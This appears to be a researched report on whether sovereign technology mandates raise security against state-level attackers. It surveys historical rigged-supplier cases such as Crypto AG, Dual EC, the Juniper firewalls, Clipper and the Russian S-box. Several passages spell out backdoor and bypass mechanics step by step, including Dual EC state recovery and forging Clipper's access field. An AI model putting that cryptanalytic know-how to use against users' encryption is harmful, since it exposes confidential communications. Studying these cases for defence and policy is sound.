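# Do sovereign technology mandates raise or lower security against capable adversaries?

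## Sovereign technology mandates and the attackers they are meant to stop

Governments sometimes require public bodies and critical industries to use domestic technology, and it is unsettled whether such rules make a country more or less secure against well-resourced attackers. In November 2026, Indian officials were considering whether to tell critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier AI models (the most capable models) completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

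The idea behind these rules is usually called digital sovereignty, which Baldoni and Di Luna (2025), in *Sovereignty in the digital era*, define as a government's right to manage its national cyberspace, including the networks, data and wealth within it. According to Sarkar's *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), the concept emerged in the late 1990s and spread after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Sarkar also compiled 22 cases, from 2005 to 2025, in which a European public body moved away from a market-leading product or file format. Digital sovereignty is a listed motive in one of the 15 cases before 2020 and in six of the seven from 2020 onwards. In most of the other early cases, the motive was cost or fear of lock-in to a single vendor. Resistance to intrusion is not a listed motive in any of the 22, although Denmark's digital ministry did give "risk"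 as a reason in 2025. Most of these were choices that an authority made about its own software, whereas a mandate takes the choice away from the user.

### What counts as a mandate

A sovereign technology mandate requires certain users to buy or run technology designed, built or controlled in their own country, regardless of its quality.

Mandates vary a good deal in strength, and also in what they cover. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that "sovereignty" has meant anything from full self-sufficiency to a mild preference in procurement. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides AI into data, computing hardware, models, and norms such as safety rules, and a government can require domestic control of one of these while importing the rest. A rule that requires a local model may still leave that model running on foreign chips. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*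 (2026) therefore treats control over AI as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

Several other policies look similar and have different effects on security:

- A ban on one named foreign supplier leaves the buyer free to choose among everyone else. The United States barred the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE from its national networks in 2019, but it had no major domestic maker of cellular equipment, so operators could turn to Nokia of Finland or Ericsson of Sweden.
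- A data-localisation rule governs where data physically sits. Foreign software can still process it.
- A subsidy pays domestic producers and obliges nobody to use what they make. India's ₹10,372 crore IndiaAI Mission, which is backing 20 models from 12 startups, is a subsidy.
- A certification rule sets conditions that a maker from any country can meet. The American requirement that federal contractors supply a list of their software's components works in roughly this way.

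In practice, mandates overlap with certification rules and subsidies. A certification test that only local firms can pass is effectively a mandate, and governments often subsidize a product before mandating it because they can hardly require one that does not exist.

### The capable adversary

A capable adversary is a state intelligence service, or a group with similar skill, money and patience, that picks its targets and keeps trying. Salt Typhoon, the Chinese state-linked group that broke into American telecom companies, is an example. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) quantifies attackers' capability with a scale in which each tier describes the resources behind a single operation.

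| Tier | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | several days | $1,000 | hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 | several months | $1 million | criminal syndicates, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 | a year | $10 million | state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | top-priority operations of the strongest states |

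Capable adversaries occupy the top two tiers. Their operations have more money than those in lower tiers and also draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

Defences that stop criminals may not stop a capable adversary. A criminal wants a return and will usually move to an easier victim if the first one is difficult. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files cannot switch to another target, so it waits or tries another way in. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) shows this difference in the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Among criminals, the median time between one gang's break-in and its hand-off to a second gang fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Spies try to stay, and their intrusions went undetected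 for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Some espionage groups install malware on routers and other network devices that cannot run ordinary monitoring software. One family of this malware, BRICKSTORM, has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, by which time an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days has no record of how the attacker got in.

Prompt patching is probably the best single defence against ordinary crime, but it also loses much of its value against capable adversaries. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a vulnerability, on average, seven days before the patch comes out.

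The tiers overlap, however. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) attributed nine of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was available to financially motivated groups. They attributed more such flaws to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to government clients, than to traditional state espionage groups. A government with little hacking talent of its own can therefore buy some of the abilities of a capable adversary.

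### Five routes of harm

A capable adversary, or the government of a supplier's home country, can do harm through a technology product in five main ways.

- Hostile supplier: the supplier works against its customer, by choice or because its government compels it.
- Weak design: the product works as its makers intended, but what they intended does not give enough protection.
- Exploitable flaw: the makers left an unintended mistake in the product, and an attacker uses it.
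- Hijacked update channel: an attacker takes over the mechanism by which the product receives new code from its maker, and sends code of its own.
- Supply cutoff: a vendor or a foreign government withdraws the product, its updates or its support.

A sovereign technology mandate most directly addresses hostile suppliers and supply cutoffs. It does much less to prevent the hijacking of a supplier's updates, because the attackers are not part of the supplier. In the 2020 breach of SolarWinds, an American company, attackers got into the updates of a widely used network-management product and through them reached thousands of organisations, including US government agencies.

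The five routes also differ in how well a customer can defend itself without changing supplier. Baldoni and Di Luna argue that a user can keep its data secret on untrusted telecom or cloud systems by encrypting everything before sending it. Encryption does not help if the supplier stops supplying, a risk they consider much harder to mitigate.

Stolen passwords are missing from the list because they work against a product from any country.

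### Ciphers, backdoors and zero-days

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone who holds the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ 128-bit keys. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about one second, but would need some ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. Key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, because a badly designed cipher can give an attacker a shortcut to even a long key.

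Software makers use related mathematics to sign each update with a private key, and the customer's machine accepts any code with a valid signature. An attacker who steals the key, or who breaks into the maker's systems and alters an update before it is signed, can pass off malicious code as genuine.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that someone put there on purpose. It can look exactly like an honest mistake, so it is hard to prove an accusation or check a denial. A supplier with an update channel can add a backdoor after delivery.

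A zero-day is an exploitable flaw that the maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists. Charrier and colleagues at Google instead count any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and they found 90 in 2025. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation they attributed to state espionage groups involved security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

### AI models and their weights

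An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, with few hand-written rules. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but users without a copy depend on someone who has one.

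RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. Developers of closed frontier models keep the weights, and customers send requests over the internet to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can therefore change the model or end access remotely.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. No government can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds, but running one can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to serve it. Mandates are also harder to apply when a domestic firm takes a foreign open-weight model and trains it further on local data, because officials have to decide whether the result counts as local.

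### The case for mandates

1. Governments can compel foreign suppliers to act against their customers.
2. Local supply closes that route.
3. The state can inspect local products.
4. Nobody abroad can switch local products off.

The legal part of the first premise is easy to establish. The US CLOUD Act allows American authorities, with a judicial order, to demand data that American cloud companies hold at home or abroad, without having to tell the government of the country the data came from. China's counterespionage law, as revised in 2023, obliges Chinese cloud companies to cooperate with the intelligence services on request. These laws do not show how often governments use such powers against a supplier's customers.

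The fourth premise became much more concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it disabled the models for everyone. India's government then began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, as Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Even with no such order, vendors may raise prices, alter a system's performance or suspend service without warning, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for governments.

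The other two premises depend on more than they first appear to. A local supplier has suppliers of its own. Baldoni and Di Luna observe that regional firms often have to partner with global ones to deliver advanced products, so foreign code can arrive inside a domestic product, although they add that regional firms may have shorter supply chains, which are easier to secure. Inspection requires audit access, meaning both the right and the practical ability to examine a product's code and build process or, for AI, its weights, training data and logs. A government can give itself the right by law, but the ability depends on having skilled people, and a country that lacks them does not gain them by changing supplier.

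### The case against mandates

1. Local products are weaker than the best available.
2. Capable adversaries mostly use flaws and stolen credentials.
3. Required products become concentrated targets.
4. Isolation delays fixes.

The first premise rests partly on scale and partly on incentives. A mandate makes customers buy a product whatever its quality, so the seller has less reason to spend money on finding its own mistakes. For AI, this weakness is called the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between the product a mandate allows and the best one available. This gap matters for security because defenders increasingly use AI to find and repair flaws.

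A lot of evidence supports the second premise, but it is biased. Exploits were the most common way in across Mandiant's 2025 cases, at 32%. In cloud systems, according to SecurityWeek's breakdown, voice phishing led with 23%, while stolen credentials accounted for 16% and exploits for only 6%. Talos, the threat-research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, finds that state-sponsored groups with quite different aims all rely on old and new vulnerabilities, working credentials and social engineering. Woodward and Rogoyski also hold that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. However, Mandiant's percentages mix criminals with spies, and all such evidence covers only the intrusions that somebody noticed. A supplier that quietly copies its customer's data may never produce a recorded incident. The figures are therefore rather poor evidence that hostile suppliers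 don't matter, although they are good evidence that flaws and credentials matter a great deal.

Concentration is a problem for foreign products too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled over 8 million computers worldwide, with no attacker involved. The largest technology companies also suffered more zero-day exploitation in 2025 than any other group of vendors. A mandate changes who shares the product. If every critical department in one country must run the same software, an adversary interested in that country has only one product to study, and perhaps few outsiders are looking for the same flaws in order to report them. Attackers target small vendors too. In 2025 they exploited one zero-day each in the products of 20 different vendors. The BRICKSTORM operators also targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source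 code, which can help them find new flaws in those companies' products. A similar theft from a mandated supplier would endanger every user the mandate covers.

The fourth premise concerns interoperability, a product's ability to work with the standards and systems that others use. *Sovereign AI* warns that sovereign policies can undermine it. A product built on shared standards benefits when anyone finds and fixes a fault in them, while users of a national variant have to wait for its maker to fix faults.

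All eight premises could be true together. A mandate might shut out a hostile supplier and still leave a country less secure, if its adversaries seldom needed the supplier's help and the local replacement had more vulnerabilities. The effect also depends on who the adversary is. Baldoni and Di Luna treat trust as a relationship between a provider and a country, so Microsoft is trusted for the United States and untrusted for China. A country that buys from its main rival has far more to gain from local supply than one that buys from an ally and worries about a third state. The following sections examine the premises in turn, starting with cases in which foreign suppliers acted against their own customers.

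## Foreign suppliers used against their own customers

The best-documented cases of governments using suppliers against their customers involve encryption equipment, which buyers trust to protect the messages that foreign intelligence services most want to read.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, mostly for governments. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes a handshake deal between its founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel), reports that American agencies used the company with its owner's consent from the 1950s. In 1970 they took it over jointly with the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. A Liechtenstein law firm concealed the new owners, and most employees never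 knew about them. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

In the 1950s Hagelin sold his best machines only to countries friendly to the United States. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, wrote manuals that led other customers to choose weak settings. Once the machines became electronic, the NSA could put the weakness into the cipher itself. The company then made "strong" devices and "weak" ones that an intelligence service could break with realistic effort.

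*Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) describes a common way to weaken cipher machines. Many electronic ciphers of the period used shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at each step and take in a new bit calculated from the old ones. The machine mixed several registers into a long stream of apparently random bits and combined it with the message. In a good design, the stream reveals nothing about any single register. If the stream matches one register noticeably more than half the time, a codebreaker can test every starting position of that register alone and keep the best fit. For a machine with registers of 20, 21 and 22 bits, trying every combination would take 2⁶³ attempts, or about nine billion billion, while attacking the registers one at a time would take about 7.3 million. A buyer who checked only the key length would not have noticed this weakness. The method, called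 the correlation attack, became public only in the late 1980s, after intelligence agencies had been using it for some time.

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines (Nehring, *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, 2020), and Jacobs puts the company's share of the non-communist market at 70 to 80%. Its customers included Iran, Saudi Arabia and the Vatican, and Daily Sabah (2020) adds India and Pakistan. The South American dictatorships that hunted down their opponents together in Operation Condor were also customers (National Security Archive, *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices*, 2020). The United States and West Germany also read the traffic of friendly states such as Italy, Spain and Ireland. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company.

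According to the Washington Post, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from Crypto AG machines. Intercepted messages from Libya's embassy in East Berlin let President Reagan blame Libya for the 1986 bombing of a West Berlin discotheque. In 1989, messages sent on the Vatican's machines revealed that Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy there.

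Jacobs revealed that the BND also passed the rigged algorithms to Denmark, France, Sweden and the Netherlands, its partners in a secret alliance named Maximator. Dutch codebreakers could therefore read Argentine naval and diplomatic messages before the Falklands war of 1982. Britain could not, and a Dutch specialist travelled there to explain how the machines worked. Argentina found out during the war that someone was reading its messages, but it could not replace its equipment quickly, so it changed its keys every hour instead of every three days. This made the codebreaking much harder.

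Suspicions did not end the operation. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for almost a year, although he knew nothing about the operation. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company while it worked to break the weak machines. Reporters from the Washington Post and the German and Swiss public broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story in February 2020, after obtaining the CIA's internal history. Schneier points out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that the rigging had long been known and only the documents were new.

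### Other rigged machines

Crypto AG was the largest case but not the only one. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, made a secure cipher device called the Aroflex, which NATO approved for its own use. When Turkey, a NATO member, approached Crypto AG for new equipment for its internal messages, the United States wanted to sell it rigged machines, but West Germany objected. The Americans then bypassed their partner and, through a Dutch government security agency, asked Philips to make a rigged Aroflex for Turkey. Philips complied. The agency did not tell the Dutch codebreakers, who were baffled when unfamiliar Turkish messages began to appear.

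Philips also weakened the encryption in a consumer product. In the early 1980s, the Amsterdam company Text Lite designed a pocket telex that used DES, a strong cipher at the time. The Dutch radio programme Argos reported in *Former Philips top cryptographer admits to compromising encryption devices* that Philips managers told Text Lite's director they wanted the product off the market. The NSA had asked for this, and the Dutch security service helped. Philips then released its own version, with the encryption cut from 64 bits to 32. That divides the number of possible keys by about 4.3 billion, so a search that would have taken a year takes less than a second.

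### Dual EC

A supplier can also pass on a weakness that someone else designed. Encryption needs random numbers, which computers usually make with a generator, a program that expands a small secret "state" into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream, including future keys. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, published a standard that included Dual EC, a generator the NSA had designed.

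Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a particular equation. A computer can easily multiply a point *P* by a whole number *s* to get another point, *sP*. Working backwards from *P* and *sP* to *s* is infeasible with any publicly known method if the curve is large enough. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*, which everybody could see. Writing x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, one step goes as follows:

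1. The generator starts from a secret state *s*.
2. It calculates the next state, *s′* = x(*sP*).
3. It calculates x(*s′Q*), a 256-bit number, drops the top 16 bits and outputs the other 240.

The trouble starts if someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Whoever chose the points could easily have such a number, by picking *d* first and calculating *Q* from it. That person can break the generator after seeing a single full output:

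1. Guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries.
2. For each guess, use the curve's equation to recover the point *s′Q*. The equation leaves two possible values of *y*, but both lead to the same answer.
3. Multiply by *d*. Since *d*(*s′Q*) = *s′*(*dQ*) = *s′P*, the first coordinate of the result is the generator's next state.
4. Run the generator forward from that state and compare the result with a little more of the real output, to discard wrong guesses.

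From then on the attacker can predict everything the generator produces. Someone who has the same two points but not *d* cannot use the backdoor.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007 but could not say whether anybody held a *d*. In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on Snowden's documents, strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately engineered the weakness. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) recounts that NIST withdrew its recommendation, conceding that it had not described "the provenance" of the points. Few products appear to have used Dual EC, according to the same paper, but one that did was a widely sold firewall.

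### The Juniper firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments, including the US federal government, used these devices to run VPNs, which are encrypted links across the internet. Five days after the announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported on Cryptography Engineering (2015) that the devices appeared to have contained a potentially backdoored random number generator, based on Dual EC, for years.

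Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues worked out what had happened by comparing dozens of versions of Juniper's software (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016, retold in the later article *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*). Somebody had got into the source code by 2012 and replaced the constant *Q*, along with the expected result of a self-test that would otherwise have failed. The intruder presumably knew *d* for the new *Q*, and so took over the existing backdoor, while anyone who had held the key to the old *Q* lost access. The altered versions shipped from August 2012 until December 2015.

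Juniper itself had made the attack possible in an October 2008 release. In 2013 the company said its devices were safe because they passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator that would hide its structure, but the second generator never ran. Its code was a loop that stopped once a counter passed 31, and another routine had already set that counter to 32, so the devices gave out raw Dual EC output.

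Several other changes in that release also helped an attacker. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other a random number, the nonce, which an eavesdropper can read. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of one Dual EC output to recover the generator's state, so the old nonces would have been too short, but the new ones contained 30 bytes of one output. The software also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret numbers used to agree on a key. An attacker could therefore often use a nonce to recover the state from which the device would later generate its secret.

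To test this, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a *Q* of their own, and recorded three VPN connections with different settings. They decrypted each connection using only its own traffic. The attack does not work on every type of connection. For example, an older type protected by a strong shared password would have stayed secure.

Testing from outside would have revealed nothing, because the output looked equally random with either *Q*. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS under American government standards also missed the dead loop. Checkoway and colleagues could not establish who made the 2012 change, whether anybody knew the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*, or why Juniper's engineers made the 2008 changes, and Juniper has declined to explain.

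The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use NOBUS, for "nobody but us". It openly proposed such a system in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would have given the government a copy of each key. Friendly states in the Maximator alliance were able to use a hidden weakness by invitation, but in the Juniper case an outsider took one over without permission by changing a few constants.

### Interception in transit and the NSA's entry into Huawei

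An intelligence service can also turn a supplier's product against the buyer without the supplier's help by tampering with it in transit, a practice called interdiction. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. It described how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to foreign customers, took the packages to a secret site, installed surveillance implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. One implant connected back to the NSA several months later. A photograph showed staff opening a box from Cisco, whose chief executive, John Chambers, then complained to President Obama.

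Two months earlier, the New York Times and *Der Spiegel* had reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters network and copied internal email and source code. The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military and to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment, because many of its targets used it. The published material is less clear about how far the NSA succeeded, but it does show that a country can avoid American suppliers and still be exposed to American intelligence.

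### How common hostile supply is

It was close to normal for suppliers of cipher machines to work against their own customers. Jacobs writes that only a few companies sold such hardware in the early years of Maximator, and that western intelligence services controlled most of them. In 2007 the Swiss defence department told the GPDel in a fact sheet that many makers had deliberately built weaknesses into the devices they sold to certain customers, at the prompting of the United States and some of its allies.

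The market for cipher equipment was very unusual, though. A handful of companies sold a product bought mainly by diplomats and armies, and the seller knew whose messages each sale would carry. Encryption became an ordinary part of software in the late 1990s, and Crypto AG had long since lost its leading position by the time the CIA closed it. There are few well-documented cases outside encryption, and it would be wrong to assume that suppliers of office software or cloud storage are used against their customers as often as cipher makers were.

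Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from the known cases, because discovery is biased in both directions. Most cases probably stay hidden for a long time, and some forever. The CIA's history of Crypto AG became public half a century after the company's purchase, and only through a leak. The Snowden leaks revealed interdiction and the entry into Huawei. Juniper's own review found the 2012 change, but more than three years later.

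However, some of the evidence is exaggerated. The BND's history claims that the operation influenced, and perhaps decided, the outcome of the Falklands war. Jacobs warns that the American and German histories contain inaccuracies, claim too much credit, and were written by people who were not close to the codebreaking. Suspicion can also make an honest mistake look like a backdoor. The 2008 changes at Juniper look planned when listed together, but careless engineering could also explain them.

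Nearly all of the detailed evidence concerns the United States and its partners, because their documents are the ones that leaked. It shows little about how often China or Russia does the same, and the absence of a Chinese equivalent of the CIA history is weak evidence that no such operation exists.

There are far fewer known cases of hostile supply than zero-days used by attackers in a single year, but even a few can matter a great deal. A company can patch a zero-day once somebody finds it, whereas a rigged cipher exposed a government's most sensitive messages for decades, with no intrusion for its defenders to notice. The premise that foreign suppliers are sometimes turned against buyers is sound, and it matters most for encryption and network equipment bought from a country that has a reason to spy on the buyer.

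### Would a domestic supplier have escaped?

Some of these attacks depended on the supplier being foreign, and others did not.

| Case | Would home supply have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Crypto AG's foreign customers | Yes, if the country could make a sound cipher and run it properly |
| Turkey's rigged Aroflex | Yes, on the same condition |
| Dual EC | Only if the local maker had also avoided the American standard |
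| Juniper's American customers | No, Juniper was their domestic supplier |
| Interdiction | Mostly, although imported parts could still be intercepted |
| Huawei's Chinese customers | No, Huawei was their domestic supplier |

Switzerland is the most instructive case because it had domestic suppliers in a market full of rigged machines. The GPDel concluded that Crypto AG never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could inspect the devices and influence their design. It thought this was possible only with a manufacturer that develops and builds its products in Switzerland, so it called it irresponsible for the federal government to buy encryption from abroad. This is probably the strongest official argument for a sovereign technology mandate in any of these cases.

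The same investigation also gives reason for doubt, because another Swiss company sold insecure devices to the Swiss federal administration, including the intelligence services. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a summary on the Electrospaces blog, SRF identified the company as Omnisec, whose customers also included the bank UBS. The defence department learned of the problem between 2002 and 2008 and closed the gap.

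Ownership is also hard to check. The GPDel wants suppliers to be demonstrably Swiss-owned as well as Swiss-based, but Crypto AG looked entirely Swiss and the federal police had failed to find its owners. The Swiss seem to have been protected by their own skill in cryptology, which let them find and repair weaknesses in several types of device. The repairs were not fully independent, because they relied substantially on information from the Swiss intelligence service, which had reliable access to the details of Crypto AG's ciphers only because the Americans agreed.

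The Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG, but they had large codemaking organizations of their own. Most Crypto AG customers did not, and a mandate would have left them to build or operate their own systems. Turkey's experience before it adopted the rigged Aroflex suggests the risk. It had encrypted its internal messages on French machines that used a one-time pad, a key as long as the message that is never reused. A one-time pad is unbreakable if users follow that rule, but Turkey ran the same key tapes in a loop, and several foreign services read its messages without the manufacturer's help.

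## National ciphers: whether a state's own design can be trusted

A government that worries about rigged foreign ciphers can design its own, as China, Russia and South Korea have done. This removes a foreign government's chance to weaken the cipher before delivery, but it doesn't show that the cipher is secure.

### Why a cipher needs outside attackers

Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, is that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. A cipher should meet this standard because its design is in every machine and manual and will probably leak, and because replacing a system takes far longer than changing a key, as Argentina found during the Falklands war.

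Modern cryptographers want cipher designs published because nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use is secure. The main evidence for a cipher's security is that many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Most ciphers repeat one scrambling step, called a round, about 10 to 32 times, so researchers start by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The number of rounds the best attack can't reach is the cipher's security margin. An attack counts if it takes less work than trying every key, even if it needs more data than anyone could collect, so many published attacks have no practical use.

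Only the owner's staff and foreign intelligence services try to break a secret cipher, and the foreign services do not report what they find. Secrecy does deny adversaries a head start, and the NSA still uses some secret ciphers for its most sensitive traffic. That may be reasonable for an agency with so many cryptographers, but few other governments could review a cipher as thoroughly in private.

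### The AES contest

In 1997 NIST invited replacements for DES, the American encryption standard. The NSA had helped to shape part of DES in the 1970s without explaining why, and for years outsiders suspected a backdoor. That part in fact protected against an attack that academics discovered only around 1990, so an unexplained design can hide a strength as well as a weakness. However, the NSA had also favoured the short 56-bit key that eventually made DES insecure.

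NIST accepted 15 designs from around the world, and the entrants tried to break each other's designs. Cryptographers found a flaw in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. Three of the five finalists came from American teams, but in 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for top-secret information.

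The best attack on full AES-128 is about four times faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, which makes no practical difference. The United States also gave up very little control by choosing a foreign design, because Belgium cannot withdraw or alter a published algorithm and any American company can write its own implementation.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

The US government had taken the opposite approach in April 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls and data. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and the government kept it classified, apart from showing it to a small panel of civilian experts. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone encryption device that used DES. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead, and AT&T recalled the DES models.

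Clipper had key escrow, meaning that the government could obtain a copy of every key. Two federal agencies were each to hold half of a "unit key" for every chip. At the start of each session, the sending chip transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field with three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that session, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number calculated from the session's data to detect tampering (16 bits)

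The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all chips shared. An official with a wiretap could use the family key to read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their halves of the unit key, and recover the session key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, defeated this check using only the chip's normal interface. The receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it could verify the checksum but not whether the 80 bits really held the session key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains that because the checksum is only 16 bits long, a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could feed random strings to their own chip until one passed, then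 transmit it. The conversation would proceed normally, but a wiretapper would find random bits where the serial number and key should be.

The search takes 65,536 tries on average. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per encryption call on a prototype card, so the search would take a little over 40 minutes. That is too slow for a telephone call but acceptable for email or stored files. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to about five years on the same card. Cheating was easier if both users were willing, because the receiver could generate a valid field and feed it to their own chip, and the sender never had to transmit one.

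NIST replied that government researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it because exploiting it took "substantial time and trouble". If so, they had accepted a flaw in the system's main purpose, government access to Clipper traffic. The flaw could block that access, but it did not let outsiders read the traffic.

The cipher itself held up better. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and within about a year academics had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. Nobody has published a useful attack on all 32, although an 80-bit key is now too short for new systems. Clipper illustrates two risks of a national cipher. Its designers may make mistakes outside the cipher, and its own government may want a way in, which would expose every user if somebody stole the escrowed keys.

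### Russia's unexplained table

Russia standardised the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the block cipher Kuznyechik, which has a 256-bit key, in 2015. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint for uses such as digital signatures. A Russian technical committee, TC26, published both designs in full, which satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, but held no contest and explained little about one component.

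That component is the S-box (substitution box), a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. Both algorithms use the same table, in which 0 becomes 252 and 1 becomes 238. Every other step is linear, meaning that each output bit is a sum of input and key bits. Without the S-box, someone with a few messages and their encrypted versions could write the cipher as linear equations and solve them for the key.

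The designers said in 2013 that they preferred to find S-boxes by random search because the results have no pronounced mathematical structure for an attacker to use. *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) showed that their S-box is highly structured.

Cryptographers often treat the 256 bytes as a small number system, called a finite field, with its own addition and multiplication. Every byte except zero is then a power of a single element α, from α⁰ to α²⁵⁴. Since 255 = 17 × 15, each of these bytes can be written as α^(*i* + 17*j*), with *i* between 0 and 16 and *j* between 0 and 14. For every *i* except 0, the table follows one rule:

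π(α^(*i* + 17*j*)) = κ(16 − *i*) ⊕ (α¹⁷)^*s*(*j*)

Here π is the table, κ is a simple function with 16 possible outputs, *s* reorders the 15 values of *j*, and ⊕ adds two bytes bit by bit. Because *i* affects only the first term and *j* only the second, the table handles two parts of the input separately and adds the results. A similar rule covers the remaining 16 bytes.

Perrin named such tables TKlogs and counted them. There are 16 ways to define the multiplication, about 2³⁰·³ × 2⁸ choices of κ, and 15! (about 2⁴⁰) choices of *s*, which makes about 2⁸²·⁶ TKlogs in total. There are 256! (about 2¹⁶⁸⁴) ways to rearrange 256 bytes, so the probability that a random rearrangement is a TKlog is about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹. *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020), Perrin's later explanation for general readers, compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

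Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, gave the designers' account to the international standards body ISO. They wrote that the table came from a pseudo-random search in 2007 for five good properties, such as having no byte that maps to itself, and that "No secret structure was enforced". They were responding to earlier work by Perrin and two colleagues, and pointed out that any table can be described in many ways. This is a fair objection to a pattern found after a long search, but it does not make chance a plausible explanation here. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ other families as small as the TKlogs, the probability that a random table would fall into any of them would be only about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The designers have kept to their account, and one of them told Perrin in 2019 that the program that generated the table was lost.

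Resistance to the standard attacks does not explain Russia's choice of table either. Perrin generated a million random TKlogs and found that Russia's table was typical of the better ones, but that ordinary logarithm-based tables were more resistant.

The structure may not help an attacker. Other researchers have built a cipher with a deliberate backdoor, in which the S-box maps one set of simple groups of bytes to another and the remaining steps preserve those groups through every round. The Russian S-box has the right kind of groups in its output but not in its input. Kuznyechik's linear step also uses a different multiplication from the one behind the S-box, which probably breaks up the pattern. Streebog's linear step uses the same multiplication, and Perrin left open whether anyone could exploit that.

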